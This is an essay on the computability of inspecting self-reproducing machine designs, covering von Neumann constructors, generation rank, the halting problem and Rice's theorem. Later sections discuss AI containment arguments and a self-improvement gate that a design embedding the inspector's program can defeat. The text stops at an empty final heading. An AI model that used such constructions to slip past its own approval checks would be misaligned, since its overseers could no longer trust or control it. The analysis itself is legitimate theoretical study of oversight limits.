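# Can an Inspector Tell What a Machine Design Will Eventually Build?

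## Machines that build machines, and rules about what they may build

A self-reproducing machine is one that can build a working copy of itself from parts or raw materials in its surroundings. Engineers want such machines mainly for places where shipping is expensive. According to *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008), every kilogram of payload bound for space needs another eighty kilograms at launch, so it would be cheaper to send a few robots that can make the rest of a colony on site. Self-reproduction is also a worry, because if a machine copies itself and its copies do the same, only a shortage of materials or outside interference stops the process.

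One conceivable safeguard is a rule about levels. Every machine gets a level, a whole number from 0 upwards, and a machine may build only machines of a lower level than its own. A lineage, meaning a chain of machines in which each one built the next, must then come to an end, because whole numbers cannot go down for ever. A lineage that starts at level 5 contains at most six machines. (Other safeguards are physical, such as making the machines depend on a part that none of them can produce.)

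Suppose a company submits the design of an automated factory under this rule. The design is complete, with drawings, a parts list, and the control program. The factory has level 5, and the company states that it will make harvesters of level 3. An inspector must accept or refuse the design. The inspector can easily check the harvesters the company describes, but also needs to know what the factory will build in its tenth year, when the control program has worked through instructions that nobody has followed to the end by hand. If the harvesters can build anything, the inspector needs to know what they will build too. The decision must cover all the factory's descendants (its products, the products of its products, and so on), and the inspector has only a text of finite length to base it on.

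### The universal constructor

Such a rule would not enforce itself, because a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself. Von Neumann (1966) described one that does in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He also considered the argument that machines can only build simpler machines, since a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts, and a machine that makes another apparently has to contain a full plan of it, plus the equipment to carry out the plan. Against this argument, he noted that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones.

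Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes a machine floating on a lake among an unlimited supply of simple parts. The parts are switches and delays for computing, rigid girders, sensors that recognise other parts, a muscle-like part that moves things, one that welds and one that cuts. The machine catches the parts it needs and joins them. It keeps its instructions on a tape made from a zigzag chain of girders, where an extra girder at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0.

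One can make a universal constructor A from such parts. Given a tape describing any machine X, A builds X from a fixed stock of parts. A copier B duplicates any tape, and a controller C runs the other two in order. When the combined machine A + B + C receives a description of X, the controller first has the copier turn the description into two copies. Next it has the constructor build X, which uses up one copy. The controller then ties the remaining copy to X and releases the pair.

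The design of A, B and C does not depend on X, so X can be A + B + C. The machine then builds a second A + B + C that carries its own description, and this offspring can repeat the process. With two copies of the tape, the parent ends up without one, so exactly one machine is able to build at any time, though the lineage can continue indefinitely. With three copies, the parent keeps a tape and the population grows. The description can also include another machine, D, so that every generation produces a D as a by-product. A factory that makes harvesters and occasionally another factory would fit this scheme.

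The argument that builders must exceed their products fails because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length, which removes the regress. In a later version of his self-reproducing machine, set on a grid of cells, von Neumann calculated that a machine filling a rectangle of n cells needs a description at least 2n + 12 cells long, so no machine can hold its own description inside its body. The description therefore sits on a tape outside the machine. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, stresses that the machine uses this tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string to copy without interpreting it.

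The copier matters more than its simplicity suggests. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, considers the constructor A alone, with a description of A. It builds a second A, but the new A has no description, so the line stops there unless somebody supplies a new tape. If the machine also has the copier and the controller, and the tape describes the whole assembly, the line can continue, though an inspector comparing the two machines would find the same constructor in both.

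Von Neumann concluded that "complication is degenerative below a certain minimum level". Machines below that level build only machines simpler than themselves, while a well-arranged machine above it can build others at least as complex as itself. His rough guess was that the threshold would lie in the millions of parts for machines made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part, but he never defined complication exactly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a modern measure, the length of the shortest description of any self-reproducing machine.

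A safe limit on part counts also depends on the machine's surroundings. Von Neumann warned that the problem of self-reproduction disappears if the elementary parts are chosen large enough. Doubrovinski gives an extreme case, a grid in which a cell switches from 0 to 1 whenever a neighbour is 1. The 1s spread without any machinery because the grid's update rule copies them. A limit that is safe where machines start from girders and switches may be far too high where ready-made control units are available.

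### Generation rank

Counting parts was in any case a stand-in for something else, namely how many generations a machine can start. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, built a theory directly on that count. Menezes and Kabamba state its definitions compactly. A generation system consists of four things:

- a universal set U, which contains everything in play, including failed attempts at building;
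- a set M of machines within U;
- a set R of resources within U;
- a generation function G, which takes a machine x and a resource r and returns the outcome G(x, r).

If G(x, r) = y, then x can build y out of r. The outcome y may be a machine or scrap. A "machine" here is anything that can produce something, such as a robot, a bacterium or a piece of software.

Let M₀ be the set of all machines, and let Mᵢ₊₁ be the set of machines that can build some machine in Mᵢ. So M₁ contains the machines that can build a machine, M₂ contains those that can build a machine that can build a machine, and so on. Each set is a subset of the one before it. A machine has generation rank i if it belongs to Mᵢ but not to Mᵢ₊₁. A machine that belongs to all the sets has full rank.

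Suppose there are five machines, where A can build A and B, B can build C, C and E can each build D, and D can build none. One can find their ranks by identifying the machines that can build none of those present, recording their rank, removing them, and repeating the process with the rest. Menezes and Kabamba describe this as peeling away the outer layer.

| Round | Machines present | Can build none of them | Rank |
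|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | D | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | C, E | 1 |
| 3 | A, B | B | 2 |
| 4 | A | (nobody) | A has full rank |

A computer can do the same job with a square table of zeros and ones, where a 1 means that the machine in that row can build the machine in that column. A machine whose row is all zeros is in the outer layer. The program deletes that row and the matching column, and repeats until no row of zeros is left. If there are finitely many machines, the program always finishes, because every round except the last removes at least one.

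Menezes and Kabamba ran the procedure on a real system, a robot made from LEGO kits that assembles a copy of itself with the help of several work stations. They counted nine machines, including half-finished assemblies. The first round removed five of these, such as the chassis lying in position and the finished robot still on its hooks. The second round removed two assembly stations, and the third removed the robot with a gripper attached. Only the plain robot remained, with full rank. However, their list of building steps includes the robot with the gripper turning back into the plain robot, and the table of zeros and ones omits this step. If the missing 1 is restored, the procedure stops a round earlier, with both robots at full rank. Calculating the ranks is trivial once the table is right, but a single wrong entry can lead an inspector to the wrong result.

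By these definitions, every machine short of full rank can build only machines of lower rank, so it automatically satisfies the factory's level rule if "level" means generation rank. Let x be a machine of rank i, short of full rank, and suppose that it can build y. If y belonged to Mᵢ, then x would belong to Mᵢ₊₁, because it could build a member of Mᵢ. That contradicts x having rank i, so y lies outside Mᵢ and has rank lower than i. Kabamba and colleagues describe this as decay, in which rank falls strictly and irreversibly from parent to descendant unless the parent meets a threshold they named after von Neumann.

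When there are finitely many machines, the peeling stops at a core of machines of full rank, each of which can build itself or another member of the core. That product has the same rank as its builder, so every machine in the core is able to break a rule that allows machines to build only machines of lower rank. The rule therefore amounts to a ban on machines of full rank. This strict ban applies to what a machine is able to build, so in the example it excludes A even if the owner intends to supply A only with the materials for B.

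A universal constructor with all its possible tapes gives rise to an infinite collection, which needs some care. For example, a machine might be able to build, for every number n, some machine whose longest line runs for exactly n further generations. It belongs to every Mᵢ, yet every line it starts ends. "Full rank" should therefore apply only to machines whose line need not end, and this machine should rank above all the finite ranks but below full rank. The ordinals provide such ranks and, like whole numbers, cannot decrease forever. The equivalence between the rule and the ban then holds here too.

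A more practical complication is that machines can work together. In *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, Gitik (2018) changes the generation function so that a group of machines acts on a group of resources and may produce several machines at once. A group replicates itself if, given some resources, it produces exactly that group. Two machines that can build nothing alone may together be able to rebuild the pair, so an inspector who ranks designs one at a time would give each of them rank 0 and pass both.

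### Levels in the text and levels in the behaviour

The company's factory had "level 5", a term not yet defined. An inspector can read some kinds of level from the design, such as the number of parts, the size of the memory, or the length of the control program. Others, like generation rank, depend on what the machine can do. Von Neumann wavered between the two. He used "complication" to mean how involved a thing's operations are, not how involved the thing itself is, but he was willing to fall back on the number of parts as the crudest standard available.

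The two kinds of level can easily differ. A plant with ten million parts that makes only spoons has rank 0, because a spoon builds nothing. In the other direction, Kabamba and colleagues simulated a two-jointed robot arm that assembles another arm from components. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, reproduction continued. A parts list would show this change as some sensing equipment and a longer control program, and one would hardly expect those additions to decide whether the line must die out.

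A limit on the machine's own size also fails to limit its ability if the rule counts the parts of the body and ignores the instruction tape. Drawing on Alan Turing's work on computation, von Neumann explained that a machine past a definite and finite degree of complexity can imitate any other machine, even a far more complicated one, if its instructions are long enough.

Textual levels make half of the inspector's work easy, because the inspector can find the level of the factory, or of any finished product, by counting. A lineage in which every product has fewer parts than its builder must end, just as one with falling ranks must. But the rule covers everything the factory will ever build, and whichever way the products are measured, what it will build is what computability theory calls a behavioural property. Such a property depends only on what the machine does, so two designs that do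 the same things get the same answer, however they are written. When the levels are ranks, the inspector has the same difficulty with the factory's own level, which depends on what all its possible descendants can build.

### Programs as data, and the halting problem

What a factory builds depends on its control program, and questions about what programs will do have a theory of their own. It begins with the fact that a program is a piece of text. One program can take the text of another as its input, in the way that a word processor can open the file containing its own source code. A program can also run another program step by step from its text, which is how a universal computer works. (Sayama, in *On Self-Replication and the Halting Problem*, warns against confusing this with universal construction. A universal computer can simulate every other computer, a universal constructor can build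 every structure in some given set, and a machine may have the second ability without the first.)

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if one procedure always finishes and answers it correctly for every program. A procedure is anything a computer could carry out with unlimited time and memory. Mathematicians have proposed many precise definitions of a procedure since the 1930s, and all of them turned out to be equivalent. For example, whether a program contains more than a thousand lines is decidable. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

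The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives roughly the following proof. Suppose a procedure H always finishes and always answers this question correctly. Then one can write a program q that uses H as a component. Given the text of any program p, q runs H to check whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops. Now suppose q is given its own text. If q stops, H must have output no, and if q runs forever, H must have output yes. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

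The proof applies to any H, regardless of how it works or how clever its makers are. It requires only that a program can take another program as input, and that a program can contain another and do the opposite of what the contained program predicts. Von Neumann stated the conclusion for machines in general, which is that one machine can do every task that any machine can do, but no machine can determine for every task whether it is feasible.

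The halting theorem is usually credited to Turing's 1936 paper, although Hamkins and Nenu found no mention of halting in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no procedure can tell whether a program will keep producing digits forever, and then that none can tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol. The familiar argument about halting appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

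The result rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not rule out finding the answer for a particular program. Consider a program that searches through all whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops when it finds one. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, from the 1990s, shows that this program never stops. Running the program could not have shown this, and mathematicians took some 350 years to prove the theorem.

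If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. If it never stops, waiting can't confirm that, because for all the observer knows it might stop in the next minute. Questions like this are called semi-decidable, which means that a procedure eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Some "no" cases are easy, as Hamkins and Nenu point out. A program that returns to exactly the same state as before will repeat forever, and an observer can recognise the repetition. The hard cases are programs that never stop and never repeat a state, like the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No other method can confirm every "no" either. If one could, an inspector could run it alongside the program and wait for one of them to give an answer. That would decide the halting problem, which is known to be undecidable.

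Mathematicians carry the result over to other questions by reduction, a recipe that turns every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. For example, the halting question reduces to Turing's printing question, which asks whether a program ever prints a given symbol. Given any program and input, we can rewrite the program so that it prints a special symbol, used nowhere else, just before it stops. The new program prints the symbol if and only if the old one stops. A method that decided the printing question for every program would therefore also decide the halting question, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute.

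People often get the direction of a reduction backwards. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to turn the halting problem into the new problem, because turning the new problem into the halting problem shows only that the new one is no harder. Hamkins and Nenu note that both directions work for printing. One can also rewrite any program so that it stops as soon as it prints the symbol and otherwise never stops, which makes the two problems equally hard. Printing is therefore semi-decidable too, since an observer who watches the program will see the symbol if it is ever printed, but may otherwise watch for ever.

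## Why no procedure can tell, for every design, what it will build

The argument about printing applies to factories almost unchanged, with building a machine in place of printing a symbol. It proves that no inspection procedure, given a machine's complete design, can always finish and always answer correctly whether that machine or one of its descendants will ever break the level rule.

The theorem is about idealised machines. A general-purpose computer controls each builder, and nothing limits how long the machine runs, how much memory its controller can use, or how many parts it can collect. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter from an engineering study of self-replicating machines, includes much the same idealisations in its list of what von Neumann required. His machines had to be able to work as general-purpose computers, and they could draw on an indefinitely large supply of each kind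 of part. In his grid version the memory could spread as far into the neighbouring cells as the calculation needed. (With a fixed limit on time or memory, the question becomes decidable in principle.)

### The proof

Take any program P and any input w. From these one can write the design of a factory, D, which consists of von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller together with a computer. D's control program has two steps:

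1. Run P on w, with all the building equipment switched off.
2. If that run ever ends, build a copy of D.

A computer can write this design by inserting the text of P and w into a fixed template, without determining whether P stops. For the copying step, D carries its own description on a tape, as von Neumann's machine does.

If P stops on w, D eventually builds another D. The new machine has the same level as its builder, but the rule requires a lower one, so D breaks the rule. If P never stops on w, D calculates forever and builds nothing, so it complies. D breaks the rule exactly when P stops on w. Suppose an inspector had a procedure that always finished and judged every design correctly. Anyone could then decide the halting problem by writing D for any given P and w and submitting it for inspection. Since no procedure decides the halting problem, no such inspector exists.

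A copy of D is a convenient choice of forbidden machine because it is at the same level as D however the rule measures levels. Two identical machines have the same number of parts, the same length of program and the same generation rank. If P stops, every copy of D repeats the calculation and makes another copy, so D has full rank. If P never stops, D has rank 0. So no procedure can reliably tell machines of rank 0 from machines of full rank, whose line need never end.

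Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the same proof for computer programs that an AI assistant submits for execution. The forbidden act is opening a safe, and the troublesome program tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe only if it succeeds. Pérez-Acle credits the construction to Alfonseca and colleagues.

The same problem can arise a generation later. Suppose a factory builds one harvester and then shuts down for good, which an inspector can confirm by following the control program to its end. If the harvester's controller contains the two steps above, with the harvester copying itself, the factory's compliance still depends on whether P stops.

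An inspector may not recognize a pointless calculation at the start of a control program, because real controllers also plan routes and search for workable schedules before they build anything. An inspector who refused every design that begins this way would turn away many that comply. The theorem does allow for such an inspector, since it rules out only inspectors who are right about every design.

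### Machines that build better machines

The theorem would also be empty if machines could build only lesser machines, because then every design would comply and the inspector could accept them all without reading them. Von Neumann's self-copying machine shows that a machine can build its equal, but it is less obvious that abilities can keep rising from one generation to the next. *From Idea to Reality* credits von Neumann with showing how heritable changes to the instruction tape could let offspring perform more complex tasks than their parents. *Theoretical Background*, however, says he mostly did not address whether one can prove that a line of machines gets successively better.

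The logician John Myhill answered that question in 1964, in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*. He proved that a line of machines can improve without end, if improving means becoming able to prove more theorems. The construction uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent, mechanically listable set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The first machine has some true axioms and a program that prints everything that follows from them. It builds a second machine with the same program, the same axioms and one extra axiom, which states that the first machine's axioms are consistent. The second machine can prove everything the first can and at least one more theorem. The recipe for writing the next axiom is mechanical, so every later machine can apply it too.

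If a machine's level depended on the theorems it can prove, every machine in this line would break the rule. A spoon factory complies under any sensible measure. So some designs comply and others do not, and logicians call such a property nontrivial.

### Rice's theorem, and why it does not quite apply

By Rice's theorem of 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property is both nontrivial and functional. *Rice's Theorem*, a set of course notes from Harvey Mudd College, states the theorem for programs that read a piece of text and may or may not accept it. A property of these programs is functional if it depends only on which texts a program accepts. Accepting the text 00011 is a functional property, and so is accepting at least ten texts, but having at least three internal states is not.

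The proof closely resembles the one about factories. Let Y be a program with the property, and suppose that a program which accepts nothing lacks it. (Otherwise, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program M and any text w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then, if M accepts, runs Y on its own input. If M accepts w, the new program accepts the same texts as Y. Otherwise, it accepts nothing. The new program therefore has the property exactly when M accepts w, and no procedure can always tell whether M does.

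Rice's theorem as it stands does not apply here, because it concerns what a program computes, whereas building is something a controller does along the way. Consider two controllers that both run forever and never return a result. One sits in an idle loop, while the other builds a copy of its machine every week. They compute the same function, the one that never gives a value, so they share all their functional properties. Yet the first complies with the level rule and the second breaks it, so breaking the rule is not a functional property.

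The Harvey Mudd notes warn against a similar mistake, treating "rejects the text 00011" as a functional property. It isn't one, because a program that rejects everything and a program that loops on everything both accept no texts, yet only the first rejects 00011. Sayama's *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* draws a related distinction between a program that prints a static copy of its own text and then stops, and a machine that builds a copy of itself, which then starts building too.

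The remedy is to judge a machine by the record of what it does instead of the result its program returns. In Pérez-Acle's version, an observer sees a program's external acts in order, but not its internal steps or the time between acts. An act may be performing the forbidden operation, publishing a value, or returning a final answer. For a factory, each published value can be the description of a machine it has just completed. In a deterministic world such as von Neumann's grid, one program can simulate the factory and all its descendants, so a single record can cover them all.

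A rule judges behaviour if it gives the same verdict to any two designs with the same log. Suppose such a rule permits some designs and forbids others. It must either permit or forbid the idle machine, which runs for ever and does nothing visible. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm all the designs on the idle machine's side of the rule. Let q be a design from the other side. One can write a design that runs some computation out of sight and then, if the computation ends, behaves like q. If the computation never ends, an observer sees an idle machine. A procedure that eventually confirmed every design on the idle machine's side would therefore also confirm, for every computation that never ends, that it never ends, which is impossible. Every such rule about visible building is therefore undecidable, which is a form of Rice's theorem.

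### What finite evidence can confirm

Because the level rule permits the idle machine, no procedure can confirm compliance for every compliant design. Violations are semi-decidable, like halting, because an inspector can simulate the factory until it builds a forbidden machine. The number of steps then serves as a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a fixed procedure can check, since anyone can rerun the simulation for that many steps. No kind of certificate can exist for every compliant design, because an inspector could then confirm compliance whenever it held by searching through all possible certificates.

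Other rules can be harder to check. Suppose the factory must eventually fill every order it receives, with no deadline. A thousand filled orders do not show that it will fill the next one, and an order that has been waiting for ten years does not show a violation, because the delivery might come tomorrow. Pérez-Acle proves that, under such a rule, no procedure can confirm all the compliant designs or all the violating ones. The same is true of a rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret.

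Pérez-Acle also gives an exact test for which properties finite evidence can confirm. A property of designs is confirmable if and only if some program can list finite stretches of log such that a design has the property exactly when its log starts with one of them. (If a machine takes different inputs, each item on the list specifies the start of the log for finitely many of them.) It follows that further activity can never remove a confirmable property, and that every design with the property would still have it if it did only some finite part of its work and then nothing more.

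| Property of a factory | Confirmable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a forbidden machine | Yes | A finite log that contains one is enough |
| Never builds a forbidden machine | No | Further activity can take the property away |
| Builds at least ten harvesters | Yes | The log up to the tenth harvester is enough |
| Builds exactly ten harvesters | No | An eleventh takes the property away |
| Builds harvesters without end | No | No finite part of the work has this property |

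One direction of the proof is simple. If such a list exists, an inspector can simulate the factory and compare its log with more and more of the list until something matches.

Suppose a procedure could confirm a property that further activity can take away. Then some design p has the property, and some design q lacks it even though q does everything p does, in the same order, and something more. We can write a third design that behaves like p while it runs a hidden computation, and continues as q would if the computation ends. This third design has the property exactly when the computation never ends. By confirming the property, the procedure would confirm that the computation never ends, and no procedure can do this for every computation that never ends.

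Suppose next that p has the property but no finite part of its work does. The third design now imitates p until the hidden computation ends, and then stops. If the computation never ends, the design's log is the same as p's and the property holds. If the computation ends, the log is only a finite part of p's and the property fails. The procedure would therefore again confirm that a computation never ends, which no procedure can do in general. With both cases ruled out, we can produce the list by writing, for each finite log, a design that does exactly that work. The procedure then confirms the designs that have the property.

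Pérez-Acle compares this result to the Rice–Shapiro theorem, its counterpart for computed functions. In that theorem, the evidence is a finite table of inputs and outputs, and a property of functions is confirmable exactly when some program can list the tables that guarantee it. This result uses the log as evidence instead. A controller that runs for ever without returning a result has the same empty table as the idle machine, but its log may contain thousands of machines.

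### A design that does the opposite

The halting argument shows that every inspector who always gives a verdict is wrong about some design, but it doesn't identify which one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a design for an AI system that proposes changes to itself, where an automatic gate must accept or reject each change. A program scores 1 if it stops on the input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a replacement that is no improvement or rejects one that is. This means that a gate that always finishes cannot be both sound (never accepting a non-improvement) and complete (accepting every improvement). Moser and colleagues also supply a formal version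 of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

The same design works for factories. The company includes a copy of the inspector's own program in the control program, and the factory begins by running it on the factory's complete design. If the verdict is "accept", the factory builds a copy of itself. If the verdict is "refuse", it makes harvesters of level 3 that build nothing, and does nothing else. An inspector who accepts this design has let through a factory that copies itself, and one who refuses it has refused an ordinary harvester plant. (If the inspector's program never reaches a verdict, the factory waits for ever and complies, but never gets its permit.)

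The factory needs its own design as input for the inspector's program, and von Neumann's tape provides it. For programs, the corresponding tool is Kleene's recursion theorem. For any mechanical recipe that turns programs into other programs, some program computes the same function before and after the change. A program can therefore be written as if it had access to its own text. *From Idea to Reality* notes that later authors have connected von Neumann's design with this theorem. Sayama goes further and says that the usual technique for writing self-printing programs, which uses one embedded description twice, is exactly the same as von Neumann's.

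Sayama also describes how Cohen had earlier used the trick against programs that detect computer viruses. Given any such detector, one can write a program that contains the detector and replicates itself if and only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Sayama remarks that Cohen's argument would work for any other behaviour as well as replication.

Letting the inspector toss coins doesn't help. Suppose a procedure that uses coin tosses always finishes and gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most one third on any design. Because it always finishes, there are only finitely many possible sequences of coin tosses for each design. A deterministic program could go through them all, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and give the more likely verdict. That program would always be right, and Moser and colleagues have shown that no such program can exist.

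They also consider a more modest task, in which the gate only has to find one good proposal if there is one. In the factory version, a buyer has a program that generates a catalogue of designs and wants any one that complies. The first design builds a forbidden machine if and only if the inspector picks it, and all the others openly build forbidden machines. Any design the inspector picks will therefore build a forbidden machine. If the inspector instead reports that no design complies, the report is wrong, because the first design does.

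These constructions require access to the inspector's program, so a company could not use them against a secret procedure. But the theorem still applies to secret procedures. The factories in the halting argument contain no reference to any inspector, and every fixed procedure that always gives a verdict must misjudge at least one of them, although the company might not know which one.

### The Goldbach factory

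A design can be hard to judge even if it contains no copy of the inspector or anything else suspicious. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two prime numbers. A factory's controller could work through these numbers in order, trying every possible pair of primes for each one. If it finds a pair with the right sum, it builds a harvester and moves on to the next number. If no pair works, it builds a copy of the factory.

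The control program would fit on a page, and an inspector could understand every line of it. The factory complies if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle, who uses the same example with the safe instead of the factory, described the conjecture as open in November 2026, with no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program passed every test of up to a million steps. A controller that checked a billion even numbers a second would need more than sixty years to pass the range mathematicians have already checked, so the inspector can be confident about the factory's first sixty years at that speed. The inspector would have to prove the conjecture to be sure that the factory would comply forever after that.

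No single design is undecidable, including this factory. Either "accept everything" or "refuse everything" is a procedure that gives the right answer about it, though nobody knows which. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that an inspector can safely accept the factory, much as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that a search for a counterexample would never find one. But it would help only with factories whose behaviour depends on the same question.

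The Collatz conjecture fits this example less neatly, although Pérez-Acle suggests it would serve equally well. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. A controller searching for a counterexample could detect a number that led into a loop that excludes 1. It could not detect a number from which the sequence grew for ever, because the sequence might always come down later. So the conjecture could be false and the factory might still never build a forbidden machine.

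### Whether a lineage ever ends

The Collatz conjecture does match a different question about machines, which is whether a certain line of them ever ends. Each machine in the line carries a number n, follows the Collatz sequence from n until it reaches 1, and then builds a machine with the number n + 1. If the conjecture is true, the line never ends, and if it is false, some machine calculates forever and builds nothing. An observer who has watched a machine calculate for a year can't tell whether it will ever build the next one.

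Logicians rank the difficulty of such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy, according to the pattern of "for every" and "there is" that comes before a condition a computer can check. A factory breaks the level rule if there is a time by which it has built a forbidden machine, and this single "there is" puts the question in the class Σ⁰₁. The factory complies if, for every time, it has not yet built one, and this single "for every" puts the question in the class Π⁰₁. A line never ends if for every n there is a time by which the nth machine exists, and a "for every" followed by a "there is" puts the question in the class Π⁰₂. Doubrovinski makes this point about self-reproduction in general. A finite search can confirm that an object has produced N copies by some time T, but the claim that it produces N copies for every N is a Π⁰₂ sentence.

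No rephrasing of the question about lineages would put it in an easier class. Pérez-Acle proves that the question of whether a program answers every request is complete for Π⁰₂, which means that every other question in the class reduces to it. This question reduces to the one about lineages, by a generalisation of the Collatz example. Given any program, the nth machine runs it on request n and builds the next machine once the program answers. The line goes on for ever exactly when the program answers every request.

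So whether a single deterministic line goes on for ever is also Π⁰₂-complete. No procedure can confirm every line that ends, and none can confirm every line that goes on for ever. An inspector who could look up the answer to any halting problem could enforce the level rule perfectly but, by Pérez-Acle's results, still could not decide which lines end. This depends on the fact that a machine can get stuck in a calculation. If every machine were certain either to build a successor or to shut down visibly, an observer could see a line end, and deciding whether it ends would be no harder than the halting problem.

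So far, each machine has had only one possible course. But in Menezes and Kabamba's definition, what a machine builds also depends on the resource it receives, and the inspector may want to know whether every line must end whatever resources the owner chooses. If there are only finitely many kinds of resource, this changes little. Each machine then has finitely many possible products, so by König's lemma, if every line ends, there is one limit on how long any of them can be. Every line therefore ends if and only if there is some n such that no choice of resources ever yields n generations. This condition has the same logical form as the one for a single line that ends, a "there is" followed by a "for every".

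If the owner can instead choose from infinitely many resources, such as instruction tapes of any length, every line may end even though there is no limit on how long a line can be. The machine that can start a line of n generations for every n is an example. The inspector's question then starts with "for every infinite sequence of resources", and such a phrase takes it out of the arithmetical hierarchy and into the analytical hierarchy, where it belongs to the class Π¹₁.

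It is also complete for that class, which follows from Kleene's work in the 1950s. He studied trees in which each point may have infinitely many branches and a program can check which branches exist. Deciding whether such a tree has no infinite path is complete for Π¹₁. To turn a tree into a machine, let the machine store a position in the tree, and let each resource be a tape with a number k on it. If the position has a kth branch, the machine builds another machine that stores the position at the end of that branch. Otherwise it produces scrap. Every line of machines ends if and only if the tree has no infinite path. An inspector who could look up the answers to any one problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, such as the halting problem, still could not answer the question for every design.

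Under the level rule, the inspector does not have to answer this question, because the company must commit itself to a number. Suppose the company understates its factory's generation rank as 5. Then the factory and its descendants could produce six further generations from some finite series of resources, and a simulation can confirm it. The claim that the rank is no higher than 5 is therefore Π⁰₁, even if the owner can choose from infinitely many resources. If the level is a number of parts, a single product with too many parts is enough to show a violation. In either case the claim is still undecidable, but it is only as hard as the question of whether a program runs forever, and if it is true, every line must end. The rule excludes a machine that can start a line of any finite length, because the company could not truthfully declare any whole number as its rank.

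## The view that inspecting designs cannot enforce such a rule

Some writers conclude from these theorems that no inspection regime can guarantee what capable machines will do or build. Any inspector who always gives a verdict will misjudge some design, and approving one dangerous design may be enough to cause a disaster. Most of these writers write about artificial intelligence, but their question is much the same, because a program that can write and run other programs is like a machine that builds machines.

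### From halting to harm

The best-known version of the argument concerns a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) suppose that people have locked one in a perfectly secure box, where experts can study it and decide whether to let it out.

Alfonseca and colleagues divide the experts' task between two functions. Harm takes a program R and an input D, which may describe the whole state of the world, and determines whether running R on D will harm humans. Control blocks the run if so and otherwise allows it. Control would be easy to write if Harm existed, but Harm cannot exist, for the same reason that no inspector can judge every factory that runs P before copying itself. In place of the factory, they use a program called HaltHarm, which runs a given program in isolation and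 then calls a routine that harms people.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the experts only have to judge the machine in the box, not every possible program. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program as part of its work, and that its input may contain any program. Even with a fixed design, it is then undecidable which inputs will lead the machine to do harm. A universal constructor raises the same difficulty, since its tape may describe any machine.

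However, this assumption makes the inspector's original question easy. If a machine can run every program, including the harmful routine, some input will make it do harm, and an inspector can refuse it for that reason alone. Under a strict ban on machines that can build their equals, an inspector can likewise refuse a universal constructor whose owner may load any tape. The theorem shows that once an inspector approves such a machine, nobody can perfectly separate its harmful inputs from its harmless ones.

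*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, rejects the assumption, arguing that engineers could design even a very capable system so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed this option because they thought formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that machines meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such limits. They may be right, but this is a claim about engineering, and computability theory does not support it. They also state that any solution to the harm problem must simulate the program, which is wrong. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that a program searching for a counterexample would never find one, and nobody had to simulate the program to know this.

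They also claim that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They appeal to Rice's theorem, which they take to cover every nontrivial property of a Turing machine, although it covers only properties of the function the machine computes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that the theorem generally applies to traits such as intelligence. Even if it does, some displays of superintelligence would be easy to recognise. If the test is to solve a given list of a hundred open problems, an inspector can run the machine and check its solutions as they appear. But the inspector cannot always confirm that a machine which has shown no such ability never will.

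Alfonseca and colleagues make a better case with busy beavers, which show how hard even tiny machines can be to predict. A busy beaver with n states is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and leaves as many symbols on the tape as any machine of that size can. When they wrote, nobody had identified the five-state busy beaver, and there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had managed to prove run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the record holder from 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver. Researchers settled the hardest five-state machines by studying them individually, but no single method can work for every n, so an inspector with a fixed method will eventually meet designs too large for it.

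### A builder who knows the test

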